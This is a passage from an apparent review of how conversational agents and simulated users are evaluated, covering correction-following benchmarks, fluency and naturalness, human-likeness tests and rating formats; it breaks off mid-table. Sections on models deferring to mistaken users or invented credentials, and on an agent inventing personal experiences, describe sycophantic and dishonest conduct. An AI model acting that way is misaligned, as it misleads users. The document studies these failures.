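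This scale can rank an agent that acknowledges a correction but doesn't apply it above one that applies it silently. An agent that orders a hot coffee without mentioning the change has noticed the correction but not acknowledged it, so on a literal reading it scores 2. An agent that says "Hot, then" and orders a cold one scores 3. Acknowledgement is useful in speech, where customers want to know that the agent heard them, but most care more about getting the right order. Separate yes/no questions about whether the agent acknowledged the correction and whether it applied it would avoid the problem.

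When the examiner was free to interrupt, the average scores for corrections were 4.02 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, 2.88 for Moshi and 2.74 for Freeze-Omni. When it waited its turn, GPT-Realtime scored about the same (3.94), while Moshi improved to 3.46 and Freeze-Omni to 3.50. The examiner was also GPT-Realtime, which may have made it easier for that agent to talk to. Scores for following instructions tended to fall as the conversations went on and seldom returned to their starting level.

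Human annotators scored 120 of the conversations to check the model judge. Chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the annotators was 0.68 for following instructions and 0.59 for corrections, the lowest of the five measures. Lin and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed with one another, so it's unclear whether the judge scored corrections badly or corrections are hard to score.

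### Whether models keep to a constraint

A correction usually requires a response straight away, but a constraint may not matter until several turns later. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested this with 273 conversations averaging five turns and about 1,200 words. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model has to write the next reply. Three of the four kinds of test are about using what the user said earlier:

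- **Instruction retention (69 tests).** Someone planning a children's film festival begins by ruling out any film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Several turns later, they ask for historical films. *Gladiator*, rated 15, would be a failure.
- **Inference memory (113 tests).** A user looking for a restaurant mentions that their girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The user never asks for recipes without nuts, so the model has to work out that the allergy matters.
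- **Versioned editing (41 tests).** A user changes a schedule several times and then wants to go back to an earlier version. The model has to drop some of the user's requests and keep others.

The instruction-retention tests leave out one of the hardest parts of judging feedback, which is deciding whether an earlier instruction still applies. In these tests, users say that the instruction applies throughout and never contradict it later. In an ordinary conversation, the festival organiser might ask for *Schindler's List*, which is also rated 15, to show to the parents. The organiser might have lifted the rule, made an exception or forgotten the rating. Raters could disagree about which, and the best reply would probably be to ask.

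The scoring method is useful for human raters too. The person who prepared each conversation also wrote a yes/no question that a judge could answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the desserts contain nuts. The judge didn't have to find the relevant remark or decide whether it still applied, because the writer had already done both. With these questions, model judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when the judges had the whole conversation and no specific question.

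Even a specific question can be worded so that the passing answer describes a failure. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues explain that "yes" means the model passed, but a "yes" to their example question would mean that a dessert contains nuts.

Human raters also scored replies from six leading models, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the tests. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations in which at least three of the same six models failed, which lowered the scores, so this result doesn't mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet forgot most of what users told it. The models also date from 2024, so their scores can't be used to judge current ones.

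The film study could use the same approach. Before rating began, someone could list each user's requests and note how long each one applies. Raters would then check every recommendation against the list, using the film's genre, length and a short plot summary. This would take longer than asking one question about the whole dialogue, but a rater who had never heard of *Sophie's Choice* could spot the problem.

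For agents that make bookings, a computer can do part of the checking. In *Improving Multi-turn Task Completion in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems via Prompt Chaining*, Fereidouni, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare the command an agent sends to the booking system with the correct one. If the user moved a flight from Friday to Saturday and the command still has Friday, the agent fails, even if it acknowledged the change. An agent that made the user repeat the correction three times would still pass if its final command was correct, so this check can't replace a rater who reads the conversation.

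### When the user is wrong

Following the user's feedback makes the conversation worse when the user is mistaken, although it has counted as good so far.

*MultiChallenge* tests this with 50 conversations in its fourth kind of test. In one, the model has told the user to connect an e-reader to Wi-Fi and then register it. The user later says that the device is connected and that all that's left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models agreed, when they should have pointed out that the user had skipped the registration.

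*FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 591 short exchanges in Chinese to test whether a model improves a poor answer after feedback and keeps a good one when challenged. When the first answer is poor, the user might point out an error, clarify the request or give a hint. When it is good, the user might challenge it with false information, invented expertise or an unreasonable demand. In either case, the user may instead just question the answer without giving a reason.

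For the poor answers, each exchange has a checklist with weights that add up to 1:

score = sum of the weights of the items that the new answer satisfies

Suppose a user complains that a plot summary gets the ending wrong and is too long. If the ending has a weight of 0.7 and the length 0.3, a model that corrects the ending but doesn't shorten the summary scores 0.7. For good answers, the score is all or nothing. The published formula requires the model to satisfy every item on the checklist, but the accompanying text says any one item is enough.

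Evaluations should report separate scores for keeping a good answer and correcting a poor one, because a model that never changes its answer could have the same average as one that always changes it when challenged. Li and colleagues found that most of the 27 models they tested were about equally good at both, but a few small ones were much better at keeping a good answer than at improving a poor one. Hints helped models improve their answers, while false information and invented credentials often misled them. GPT-4o did the scoring and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time on a sample of 194 exchanges.

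Users know their own tastes, so an agent recommending films should rarely argue with "I don't like musicals", but users can be wrong about the films themselves. For example, someone looking for a gentle cartoon for a four-year-old might turn down *My Neighbour Totoro* and ask for *Watership Down* because it's about rabbits. An agent that replies "Great choice!" has followed the user's response, and a rater could answer "yes" to the question on the film form. But *Watership Down* is bloody, and many people who saw it at that age would want the agent to say so.

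In such cases, raters could judge both whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it should have. The second judgment would add little for most of Ryu and Ghavamzadeh's dialogues, because their simulated users talk almost entirely about what they like. It would matter much more for an agent that gives medical advice, where a user may reject a correct answer simply because it is unwelcome.

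## Fluency and naturalness: well-formed language and plausible conversation

A user's message such as "smth funny pls, not 3 hrs long" is natural but not very fluent. It has abbreviations and no verb, but plenty of people write like this in a chat window. "I would appreciate a humorous film of moderate duration" is fluent, with perfect grammar, but it isn't natural because hardly anyone would write it.

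Raters rarely get questions that keep these two qualities apart, and some researchers have asked about one under the name of the other.

### The questions behind the names

In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues tested three systems that turned data about restaurants and hotels into sentences for a spoken assistant. Crowd workers saw the data, such as a restaurant's area and price range, next to sentences from two of the systems. They scored each sentence from 1 to 6 for "naturalness" by judging whether a native speaker could have produced it. A separate score for "quality" covered fluency and grammar.

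See and colleagues did nearly the reverse in their study of chatbot repetition, using the label "fluency" for a question about how naturally the partner spoke. In *RecUserSim*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a simulated user to test restaurant recommenders and combined naturalness, fluency and clarity in a single "language quality" score.

Ryu and Ghavamzadeh treat fluency and naturalness as separate criteria. They define a natural conversation as smooth and engaging, with relevant replies, which leaves out whether people would plausibly write the messages. They define fluency as "linguistic and semantic fluency" but don't explain semantic fluency. Grammatical nonsense presumably lacks it, but many researchers would call that a lack of coherence.

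Definitions of fluency and naturalness can differ widely. In their chatbot survey, Liang and Li sorted criteria into seven groups by meaning. They grouped fluency with grammaticality and readability as a matter of writing quality, and naturalness with humanness and overall quality as general opinions of the text. Fluency was the second most common criterion in the survey, while only seven papers named naturalness. Some of the "fluency" papers had measured naturalness, so a reader who looked up only the seven that named naturalness could miss part of the evidence.

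The native-speaker question has its own problems. Native speakers make typos and abandon sentences halfway through, so a rater who takes the question literally could answer yes to almost anything. Many real users are not native speakers, so a realistic simulation of them should get a no. Novikova and colleagues' workers also saw each sentence without the surrounding conversation, so they could not tell whether it fit the context.

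Their results are still useful because raters answered both questions about the same sentences. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.81, which Novikova and colleagues explain by saying that both concern how a system words its message. Despite this correlation, the quality question alone would have missed a difference between two systems on sentences about hotels. One system averaged 4.99 for naturalness and the other 4.62, a statistically significant difference, while their quality scores were almost identical at 4.54 and 4.53.

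Longer sentences also tended to get slightly lower marks for naturalness, even though raters often prefer longer replies. The correlations were between −0.17 and −0.28, depending on the system and the data. Perhaps these rather weak systems had more chances to make mistakes when they had to fit more facts into a sentence.

### Four things a rater could judge

It helps to divide "fluent and natural" into four smaller questions. The faults below are invented.

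| Quality | What the rater needs to see | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and readability | The message | Is this message correct and easy to read? | "This film you will enjoy it the most much." |
| Fit to the situation | The message, who is writing and why | Would someone in this position write this here? | A user begins a live chat with "Dear Sir or Madam" |
| Flow between turns | The messages before it | Does this message follow on from the last one? | The user names a favourite film, and the agent says "Hello! How can I help?" |
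| Resemblance to a person | Everything the speaker has written | Does this speaker seem to be human? | A user warmly thanks the agent for each of six terrible suggestions |

Fluency means grammar and readability, and naturalness mainly means fitting the situation. Flow between turns is the same thing as staying on topic and responding to the other speaker, so a study that already has a criterion for context doesn't need to count flow again under naturalness. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh count it twice, since their definitions of naturalness and context consistency both require relevant replies.

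Raters should be asked separately whether a message seems human, because a message can suit the situation perfectly without sounding like a person. For example, "Two tickets, Friday, 7:40 pm. Confirm?" is what people expect from a cinema's booking system.

Fluency and naturalness can vary independently, as these messages show:

| | Natural | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | "Something funny, please. It's been a long week." | A user asks for "a combination of both thrilling spaceship battles and imaginative animated worlds" |
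| **Disfluent** | "smth funny pls, not 3 hrs long" | "It is a film of which the enjoyment has been had by many." |

The request for spaceships and animated worlds comes from a conversation that Ryu and Ghavamzadeh generated for comparison with their own method, by having one language model play the agent and another the user. The user's English is fluent, but when the agent offered spaceship battles, animated worlds or both, the user simply repeated the whole offer.

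Real conversations are full of messages that are natural but disfluent. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the French-language support chat of a telecoms company. The customer, whose television box won't turn on, types "su rla" for "sur la". The human adviser makes several spelling mistakes, including "passé" for "passer". A rater who marked these messages down for naturalness because of the spelling would be penalising mistakes that real people make.

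### Why fluency scores no longer tell systems apart

Fluency scores could be very informative in 2017. Some of the systems that Novikova and colleagues tested built sentences word by word after learning from noisy examples, and could produce ungrammatical text. Only 58% of all the sentences in the study got a quality score of 5 or 6. Current language models seldom make grammatical mistakes, at least in widely used languages.

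Chen and colleagues' work with Huawei shows that an assistant can score high for language while doing its job badly, so the language score alone can mislead developers. Six people rated 100 conversations from a demonstration version of Huawei's restaurant assistant and 100 from the version that went online. They gave each conversation separate scores from 1 to 5 for language, actions (whether the assistant understood the request and did the right thing) and recommendations. The demonstration version scored 4.77 for language but only 2.16 for actions and 2.06 for recommendations. The online version scored 3.81 for actions and 3.53 for recommendations, while its language score rose only to 4.90.

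Chen and colleagues also had their simulated user rate six other recommenders. When the simulated user ran on GPT-4o, the average language scores all fell between 4.97 and 5.00, leaving almost no difference between the systems. The score combines naturalness, fluency and clarity, so it can't show whether naturalness alone would have separated the systems better.

In Ryu and Ghavamzadeh's comparison of template and rewritten film conversations, raters were much more likely to see no difference between the versions on fluency than on naturalness. This makes sense because the template sentences were grammatical but stiff and repetitive, and a question about fluency is likely to miss those weaknesses.

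Fluency is still worth rating when a system runs on a very small model or in a language with little training text. For other systems, fluency ratings are most useful for checking that nothing has broken. A drop from 4.9 to 4.5 after an update would be a good reason to read some transcripts, but a rise from 4.90 to 4.95 means very little.

### Simulated users who are too polished and too helpful

Naturalness matters more for simulated users because they stand in for people. Language models have mostly learned to be helpful assistants, and they tend to keep that manner when they play a customer. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), the usual simulated users cooperate too readily and volunteer too much information. Veyret and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o mini played customers, it wrote long, well-constructed messages and skipped the steps real customers take to solve a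 problem. An agent that has practised only on such users may do badly with someone who is in a hurry or can't find their order number.

Ryu and Ghavamzadeh's simulated users have a milder form of this problem. The rewriting added an explanation to each choice, so nearly every message includes a reason, such as wanting "a lighthearted action comedy". One such message is natural, but after four the user sounds as if they are being tested. These users also tend to put the release year in brackets after a film's title, which few people do in a chat.

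The comparison conversation between two language models is worse. When the agent asks about serious and funny films, the user wants "a balance of seriousness and humor". When the agent asks about favourite actors or directors, the user names nobody but appreciates "well-developed characters and engaging storylines". The user politely answers all five questions, but the answers give the agent almost nothing to base a recommendation on.

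Some unnatural behaviour shows only across many conversations. Chen and colleagues generated 500 dialogues with each of two earlier simulators, used GPT-4o to classify the messages, and found that both simulators mostly wrote formally. A rater could not object to this in a single dialogue, because some people do write formally to a restaurant app. It was unnatural because almost all of the simulated users did it. Chen and colleagues' own simulator gives each user a preferred length, formality and amount of detail, then rewrites messages that don't match. A user who likes to be brief might have a limit of 20 words.

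Making simulated users less polished can also go wrong. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* introduces Persona Policies, extra instructions that change how a simulated customer behaves but not what the customer wants. A program writes the instructions, and a language model repeatedly revises the program. This search favours versions whose customers resemble real ones on 19 measures of wording and behaviour, and cover a similar range. One resulting program writes instructions for some customers to type "waht", avoid capital letters and hold back at least half of the information the agent asks for.

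One of these customers is trying to exchange a fleece jacket from a noisy underground train. The instructions have the customer open with "can u hear me its loud in here", which is a strange thing to type in a text chat. The disfluency does not make the message more natural. A statistical classifier that compared the conversation with real ones scored this customer 0.835 out of 1 for human-likeness. Another version of the customer, a perfectionist who writes complete and formal sentences, scored 0.25. The perfectionist's instructions are also rather extreme, but fussy customers exist, and a set of simulated users would be less realistic without any.

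### Can people tell simulated users from real ones?

In three studies from 2026, raters evaluated simulated and real users without knowing which was which. The simulators' results look impressive, but the studies are small.

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who give work to an AI agent, such as analysing data or drafting a document. The full simulator starts from a real request and works out who might have sent it. Annotators read 64 transcripts, 16 from each of four sources: real users, the full simulator, a version of the simulator with parts of the user's description missing, and a method that invented the person first and then the request. Lv and colleagues matched the number of turns across sources and gave all the transcripts the same formatting.

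Annotators judged whether each user was a real person or an AI. They answered "real" for 75% of the real users, 72% of the users from the full simulator, and 66% and 62% of those from the other two. Overall, they were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance. Lv and colleagues conclude that annotators could not reliably distinguish their simulated users from real ones.

The paper doesn't state how many annotators took part, but the percentages fit two judgements per transcript. If so, the 51.6% represents 33 correct answers out of 64, counting only the real users and the full simulator. With so few answers, the annotators' true success rate could be from about 39% to 64%. If people could tell the two apart 60% of the time, a test of this size would have less than a one-in-three chance of showing it.

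Lv and colleagues also treat the lower figures for the two weaker versions as direct evidence that their detailed user descriptions make the simulator more realistic. But the difference between 72% and 66% is about two judgements out of 32. If a 3-point gap from real users is too small to matter, a 6-point gap from a weaker simulator is little evidence of an improvement. The naturalness ratings support the claim better. On a scale from 1 to 5, real users averaged 4.03, the full simulator 3.88 and the weaker versions between 3.31 and 3.38. Without a figure for how much the ratings varied, though, it is hard to say how reliable that difference is.

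Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was −0.04. They judged most users to be real but did not agree on which ones were not. Other researchers have also found that humanness ratings have low reliability. The lack of agreement weakens the main result, because annotators who agree no better than chance may be guessing, and would then miss even a clumsy simulator. The study did not include an obviously artificial user to check whether annotators could recognise one.

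The transcripts were also short, with about six user messages each. In the real sessions that Lv and colleagues collected, users who sent more than one message averaged nearly 26. Longer conversations give raters more chances to recognize a simulator.

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, 20 people read customer-service conversations and judged whether the customer was a human or a bot, or said they weren't sure. This test had a better safeguard. It included one obvious fake, and the researchers excluded everyone who failed to call it a bot, leaving 16 annotators and 87 conversations. The annotators answered "human" for 80.4% of the customers with Persona Policies, 80.0% of the real customers and 46.5% of the default simulated customers.

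The published figures are consistent with 41 "human" answers out of 51 for the customers with Persona Policies and 20 out of 43 for the default ones. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. It also shows that these annotators could notice something artificial at least some of the time, so their failure to separate the customers with Persona Policies from real ones is stronger evidence than the similar result for PersonaForge. It still doesn't show that those customers are as convincing as real ones, because if the annotators made about 50 judgements of real customers, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be around 16 points in either direction.

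### Realistic or merely coherent?

Veyret and colleagues trained several small language models on about 88,000 real support conversations. Each model then played both the customer and the adviser in new conversations. For comparison, GPT-4o mini played the same roles from a written description, without any training on the real chats. Sixteen volunteers from the researchers' company read three real examples and then compared pairs of conversations, which could include real ones. For each pair, they chose the more realistic exchange and the one with the more coherent customer, or called a draw. Their 333 votes produced these Elo scores:

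| Source of the conversation | Realism | Customer coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Real customer and adviser | 1111 | 1056 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1103 | 1064 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 992 | 944 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 947 | 897 |
| GPT-4o mini | 845 | 1036 |

On the usual Elo scale, real conversations' 8-point lead over Qwen's means they would win about 51% of comparisons on realism. They would win about 82% against GPT-4o mini's. Training on real chats therefore seems to have improved realism much more than using a stronger model did. But the 333 votes were split among ten possible pairings of sources, an average of about 33 each, so the near tie between Qwen and the real conversations is uncertain. When Veyret and colleagues redrew the votes at random 1,000 times, the real conversations came out ahead in 59% of the draws.

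GPT-4o mini came last for realism but third for coherence, close behind the real customers, so a customer can be coherent without seeming realistic. However, the volunteers answered both questions at the same time, and Veyret and colleagues warn that one answer may have influenced the other. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the sources rank in almost the same order on both criteria. The Llama and Gemma customers may really have been less coherent, or volunteers who found an exchange unrealistic may also have marked down the customer's coherence. Giving each question to a different group of volunteers would have helped to settle this.

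Volunteers answered the coherence question about the customer alone but the realism question about the whole exchange, so the simulated adviser could have made an exchange look unrealistic. Another of the study's tests suggests that GPT-4o mini's customers were at least part of the cause. In that test, the model wrote only the customer's next message in a real conversation, and a program trained to recognise its messages classified 92.9% of the examples correctly.

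Anonymising the data may also have affected realism. In the published example, the adviser tells the customer that something depends on "your" followed by a full street address, evidently because software had replaced an ordinary word with a made-up address. Such oddities could make real conversations look fake. They could also make a conversation look real, since the volunteers had seen real examples from the same anonymised data and might have learned to expect strange addresses in them. Qwen had trained on this altered text and could imitate it, while GPT-4o mini had not.

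Although people didn't notice a difference, a program trained on whole conversations could tell Qwen's from real ones 97.7% of the time. Another program still managed 96.1% after a language model had translated everything into polite English, so the difference goes beyond spelling and tone. It may lie in patterns visible only across thousands of conversations, such as certain problems coming up too often. Some of these patterns may not matter for testing an agent, but the volunteers couldn't judge that from a few transcripts. Some volunteers also didn't know technical support well, so they could have missed a customer who solved a problem in an implausible way.

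Researchers who want to show that simulated users are as convincing as real ones should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If people judge about 80% of both groups to be human, estimating the difference to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 500 judgements of each group. Those judgements should cover many different conversations, because researchers learn little about the rest of the simulator's output by asking more people about the same 16 transcripts.

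Even a very large test would show only that readers can't spot the simulated users, not that these users are good for training or testing agents. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* addresses that more directly by comparing two customer-service agents. One had trained only on conversations with default simulated customers, and the other had also trained on conversations with the more varied ones. When 36 real people chatted with them, the first agent completed the task in 29.5% of 116 chats and the second in 36.4% of 123. The raw difference could easily be chance, although it was larger after the researchers adjusted for which tasks people had.

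### Should the agent sound human too?

A simulated user has to resemble a person to be useful, but an agent that recommends films doesn't, and copying people too closely could make it worse. For example, the adviser in the telecoms chat makes spelling mistakes because advisers type fast. A simulated adviser might need those mistakes to look realistic, but people don't want them from a support agent.

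People can also enjoy talking to something that doesn't seem human. In See and colleagues' experiment, raters found the best version of the chatbot almost as enjoyable to talk to as a person, but much less human. The chats were short and the system was old and simple, so the result may not hold for people who talk to an agent every day.

Some human qualities can be desirable in an agent. Jin and colleagues' questionnaire for conversational recommenders includes humanness and rapport, and a friendly agent may get people to say more about what they like. A game character's main purpose may be to seem human. But a friend recommending *My Neighbour Totoro* might say "I watched it constantly as a child", and the same sentence would be false from an agent. A rater asked only whether the conversation was natural might well prefer an agent that made this false claim to one that didn't.

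For most agents, raters should judge whether the messages are clear and suit the situation. If the developers also care about humanness, they should ask about it separately, because the two judgments can differ, and tell raters how to treat invented experiences. For example, the agent in Ryu and Ghavamzadeh's comparison conversation opens four messages in a row with "Great!", "Fantastic!", "Sounds great!" and "Wonderful!" Some salespeople talk like that, so a rater could reasonably find the agent humanlike and still think it should stop opening messages this way.

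## Yes/no answers, scales, comparisons and turn-by-turn labels

Raters can seem easily pleased or quite critical depending on how they are asked to answer. In Ryu and Ghavamzadeh's study, raters said "yes" to almost every question about single film dialogues but usually had a preference when they saw two versions side by side. Several teams have tested more directly how the answer format affects ratings.

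### One conversation, four results

Suppose an agent sends ten messages to someone who is choosing a film, and contradicts itself twice. It explains in its second message that it can't book tickets, but offers in its ninth to book two seats for Saturday. It also mentions in its fourth message that *Some Like It Hot* is in black and white, then praises the film's "gorgeous colours" in its sixth.

| Format | Question | Answer | What the answer leaves out |
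|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is the agent consistent throughout? | No | How many contradictions there were, and where |
| Likert scale | How consistent is the agent, from 1 to 5? | 3 or 4, depending on the rater | What the agent lost points for |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two agents is more consistent? | This one, if the other contradicts itself five times | How consistent either agent is |
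| Turn-by-turn labels | Does this message contradict an earlier one? | Yes for messages 6 and 9, or 20% of messages | How serious each contradiction is |

The yes/no answer is the easiest to give but provides the least information. If the developers fix the message about tickets, the conversation improves, but the answer is still "no". A Likert score could rise, but raters have different baselines. Someone who had wanted tickets might give the original conversation a 3, while someone who found the remark about colours funny might give it a 4. A developer could learn from comparisons that the agent beats a rival 80% of the time without learning that both contradict themselves in every conversation.

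Turn-by-turn labels show the developer which two messages to look at, but they give a slip about a film's colours the same weight as a false offer of tickets. They can also be attached to the wrong message. If the agent can in fact book tickets, its mistake was in the second message, but the label is on the ninth.

Raters also need a rule for judging messages that follow a fault. If the seventh message mentions the colours again, it agrees with the sixth but contradicts the fourth. *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) found that people had difficulty labelling a reply when earlier replies already had faults, so its human check of the faults GPT-4 had found used only the first faulty reply in each conversation.

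Researchers can also have raters score every message from 1 to 5, but averaging the scores can hide a serious error. An agent that offered tickets it can't book would still average 4.4 if eight of its messages scored 5 and two scored 2.

### The ABC-Eval study

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, which introduced ABC-Eval, Sarah Finch, James Finch and Jinho Choi compared all these formats except the single yes/no answer. They started with six chatbots and dropped two after a trial with ten students. One of the two, CEM, specialised in sympathetic replies and answered "I am sure you will do great!" when a student asked what it did for work.

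Of the remaining four, BlenderBot 2 was a general chatbot, and Blender-Decode was an earlier version of BlenderBot with a filter against contradictions. BART-FiD-RAG drew on outside documents, and Emora had the highest final score in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. The team chose them in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations with these chatbots, 100 with each, averaging about 30 messages. After each conversation, they scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, including consistency, relevance, grammaticality and overall quality. After every pair of conversations, they also chose the better one on each quality.

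Third-party raters then judged the transcripts. They scored whole conversations on the eight qualities, scored every chatbot message on the same qualities, and compared conversations in pairs. For ABC-Eval itself, they went through the chatbot's messages and ticked any of 16 behaviours they found. Altogether, each conversation received 40 kinds of label, and a second rater repeated the work on 100 conversations so that the team could measure agreement. Four of the behaviours are especially relevant to consistency, redundancy and feedback-following:

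| Label | A chatbot's message gets it for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicting something the chatbot said earlier | Praising the colours of a black-and-white film |
| Partner contradiction | Contradicting or misremembering something the user said earlier | "Since you love horror", to a user who hates it |
| Redundant | Inappropriately repeating earlier information | Explaining the same plot twice |
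| Ignore | Ignoring what the user has just said | Answering "How long is it?" with "Do you like popcorn?" |

The raters came from a group of 125 experienced annotators who earned about $20 an hour. Before they could apply the behaviour labels, they had to practise on three conversations for each task. After each one, a program showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. To qualify, they could mislabel at most two turns of the third conversation, or one for the two tasks about offensive and incomprehensible messages. So few workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, passed that the team gave up on using them.

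In the pilots, raters agreed more when they had fewer labels to keep in mind at once. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.18 in the first group, which had four to nine labels at a time, and 0.49 in a second group, which had at most four. The second group was also better educated, but among raters with graduate-level education, agreement still rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

### What the behaviour labels did better

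In the main study, raters agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most scores or comparisons. But Finch and colleagues describe training and screening raters only for the behaviour labels, so the training may partly explain the higher agreement.

The labels were also generally better at predicting which conversations the students had liked. The team calculated how much of the variation in the students' quality ratings each measure explained by itself. Because the students and the third-party raters were different people, one person's general liking for a conversation couldn't inflate both the measure and the quality rating. All four labels in the table above belonged to groups that were substantially connected to quality. Comparisons of particular qualities were the worst predictors of the students' ratings.

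To test each measure's sensitivity, the team counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots it could distinguish at the 5% significance level. They used 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 comparisons per pair.

| Quality | Behaviour labels | Score for each message | Score for the conversation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction 5, redundancy 3, partner contradiction 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
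| Relevance | Ignoring the user 2, irrelevance 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grammaticality | Hard to understand 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Overall quality | No label | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Median time | 15.2 minutes | 19.9 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

The self-contradiction label was the clearest success, separating five pairs of chatbots, while consistency scores separated at most two in any format. The partner-contradiction label did badly, but perhaps only because these four chatbots happened to contradict users about equally often. For relevance and grammaticality, scoring each message worked at least as well as labelling it.

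The test may exaggerate the labels' advantage over whole-conversation scores. Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 chatbot messages, and the test seems to have treated each message as separate evidence, although messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. This can't fully explain the labels' advantage on self-contradiction, because scores for each message presumably benefited in the same way and still separated only two pairs on consistency.

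Finch and colleagues also tested whether each measure was distinct from the others. They predicted the students' ratings from all the measures in one format, then removed measures one at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. The labels for self-contradiction, redundancy and ignoring the user each added information that the other labels lacked, while scores for whole conversations overlapped heavily.

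This overlap may have more to do with how the rating tasks were divided than with the format. Raters scored a whole conversation on all eight qualities in one sitting, but they applied the behaviour labels in eight separate tasks. A good or bad impression could therefore spread much more easily between whole-conversation scores than between labels. If raters had scored each quality in a separate task, those scores might have been more distinct too.

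The chatbots ignored the user in about 10% of their messages, and contradictions and redundancy appeared in about 5%. These rates are now dated. The pattern had already changed by 2024, when Mendonça and colleagues examined 100 dialogues in which GPT-3.5, itself now long out of date, had written both sides. They found almost no irrelevant or ungrammatical replies, but 14% contradicted or ignored earlier information, and 8% repeated it.

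### What the labels cost

Labelling the behaviours that Finch and colleagues recommend keeping took 15.2 minutes, the figure in the table, while labelling all 16 took 25.6 minutes. Scoring whole conversations took 2.8 minutes, so a team could score more than five times as many conversations in the time needed to label the recommended behaviours. The averages would then be much more precise, which might remove a good part of the difference in sensitivity.

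The students also had to hold the conversations, which took about 8 minutes each. When that time is included, a labelled conversation takes only about twice as much human time as a scored one. If a simulated user holds the conversations, they take almost no human time, and labelling again takes about five times as long as scoring.

A team that needs only a few labels can pay far less. Raters earned $0.87 per conversation for labelling redundancy and both kinds of contradiction, not much more than the $0.60 paid for eight whole-conversation scores. Ignoring the user was one of four labels in a task that paid $1.87. Model judges can apply labels on a scale that would be impractical for people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used them to collect 561,600 yes/no judgements of 4,800 messages.

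### Finer scales

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) found in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that whole-conversation scores can give very stable results. Crowd workers sent a chatbot at least ten messages, then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "The chatbot was consistent throughout the conversation," on a scale from 0 to 100 with labels only at the ends.

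Each worker talked to six chatbots, one of which was deliberately broken. It replied with random lines from other conversations after a program had replaced some of the words, which produced messages like "I i am 4 felicia!" The researchers discarded everyone who didn't score this chatbot significantly lower than the other five. That removed 31% of workers in the first run of the study and 44% in the second. They then corrected for harsh and lenient raters:

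adjusted score = (score − rater's average score) / standard deviation of rater's scores

Suppose one rater averages 40 and another 70, and both have a standard deviation of 20. If the harsh rater gives a chatbot 60 and the lenient one gives it 90, both adjusted scores are 1.

The average scores of the study's ten chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 between the two runs. The correlations for single statements were 0.96 for fluency, 0.94 for repetition and 0.90 for consistency, but only 0.65 for seeming robotic.

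This result is compatible with the weaker agreement on whole-conversation scores in the ABC-Eval study, because two people can disagree about one conversation while the average over about 100 conversations hardly changes. The chatbots also differed a lot in quality, with overall averages from 29 to 52 out of 100 in the first run, and very unequal chatbots are easier to rank consistently than ten that are all good.

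Ji and colleagues present their method as cheap, at less than $250 per run, but workers earned only $0.99 for six conversations that took about 40 minutes in total. At the $20 an hour that ABC-Eval's raters earned, the first run would have cost over $3,000.

That study can't show whether the finer scale helped, because no group used a five-point scale. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared different scales. Forty crowd workers used each of four designs to judge the readability and coherence of chatbots' replies in 50 Reddit conversations. In two designs, workers scored each reply relative to a person's reply, which had a value of 100 in one design and a value calculated by a formula in the other.

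| Design | Reliability for readability | Reliability for coherence | Correlation between the two criteria | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale from 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 33 |
| Relative to a human reply worth 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 42.8 |
| Relative to a human reply with a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 43 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 32.5 |

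Workers were most consistent with one another when the human reply was given a score of 100, but they barely distinguished readability from coherence. Someone who thinks a reply is half as good as the human one may enter 50 for both. This does little harm when researchers want a single ranking of chatbots, but it is a serious drawback when they want to know whether a chatbot is readable but incoherent.

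The comparison also can't show whether the finer scale or the human reply made workers more consistent, because both designs with a finer scale used a human reply as the reference point. Santhanam and Shaikh planned to test a continuous scale without a reference point.

### Choosing between two chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared pairwise choices with ratings of one chatbot at a time. In one pairwise design, two chatbots replied to each of a worker's messages, the worker picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. In another, the worker read two complete conversations and chose between the chatbots.

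When rating a single chatbot, workers judged after each reply whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and gave scores from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how often one chatbot would beat another. The table shows the results for overall preference. Each row compares a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot with a chatbot that the researchers expected to be worse.

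| Opponent | Choice after each message | Choice between conversations | Rating after each message | Rating at the end |
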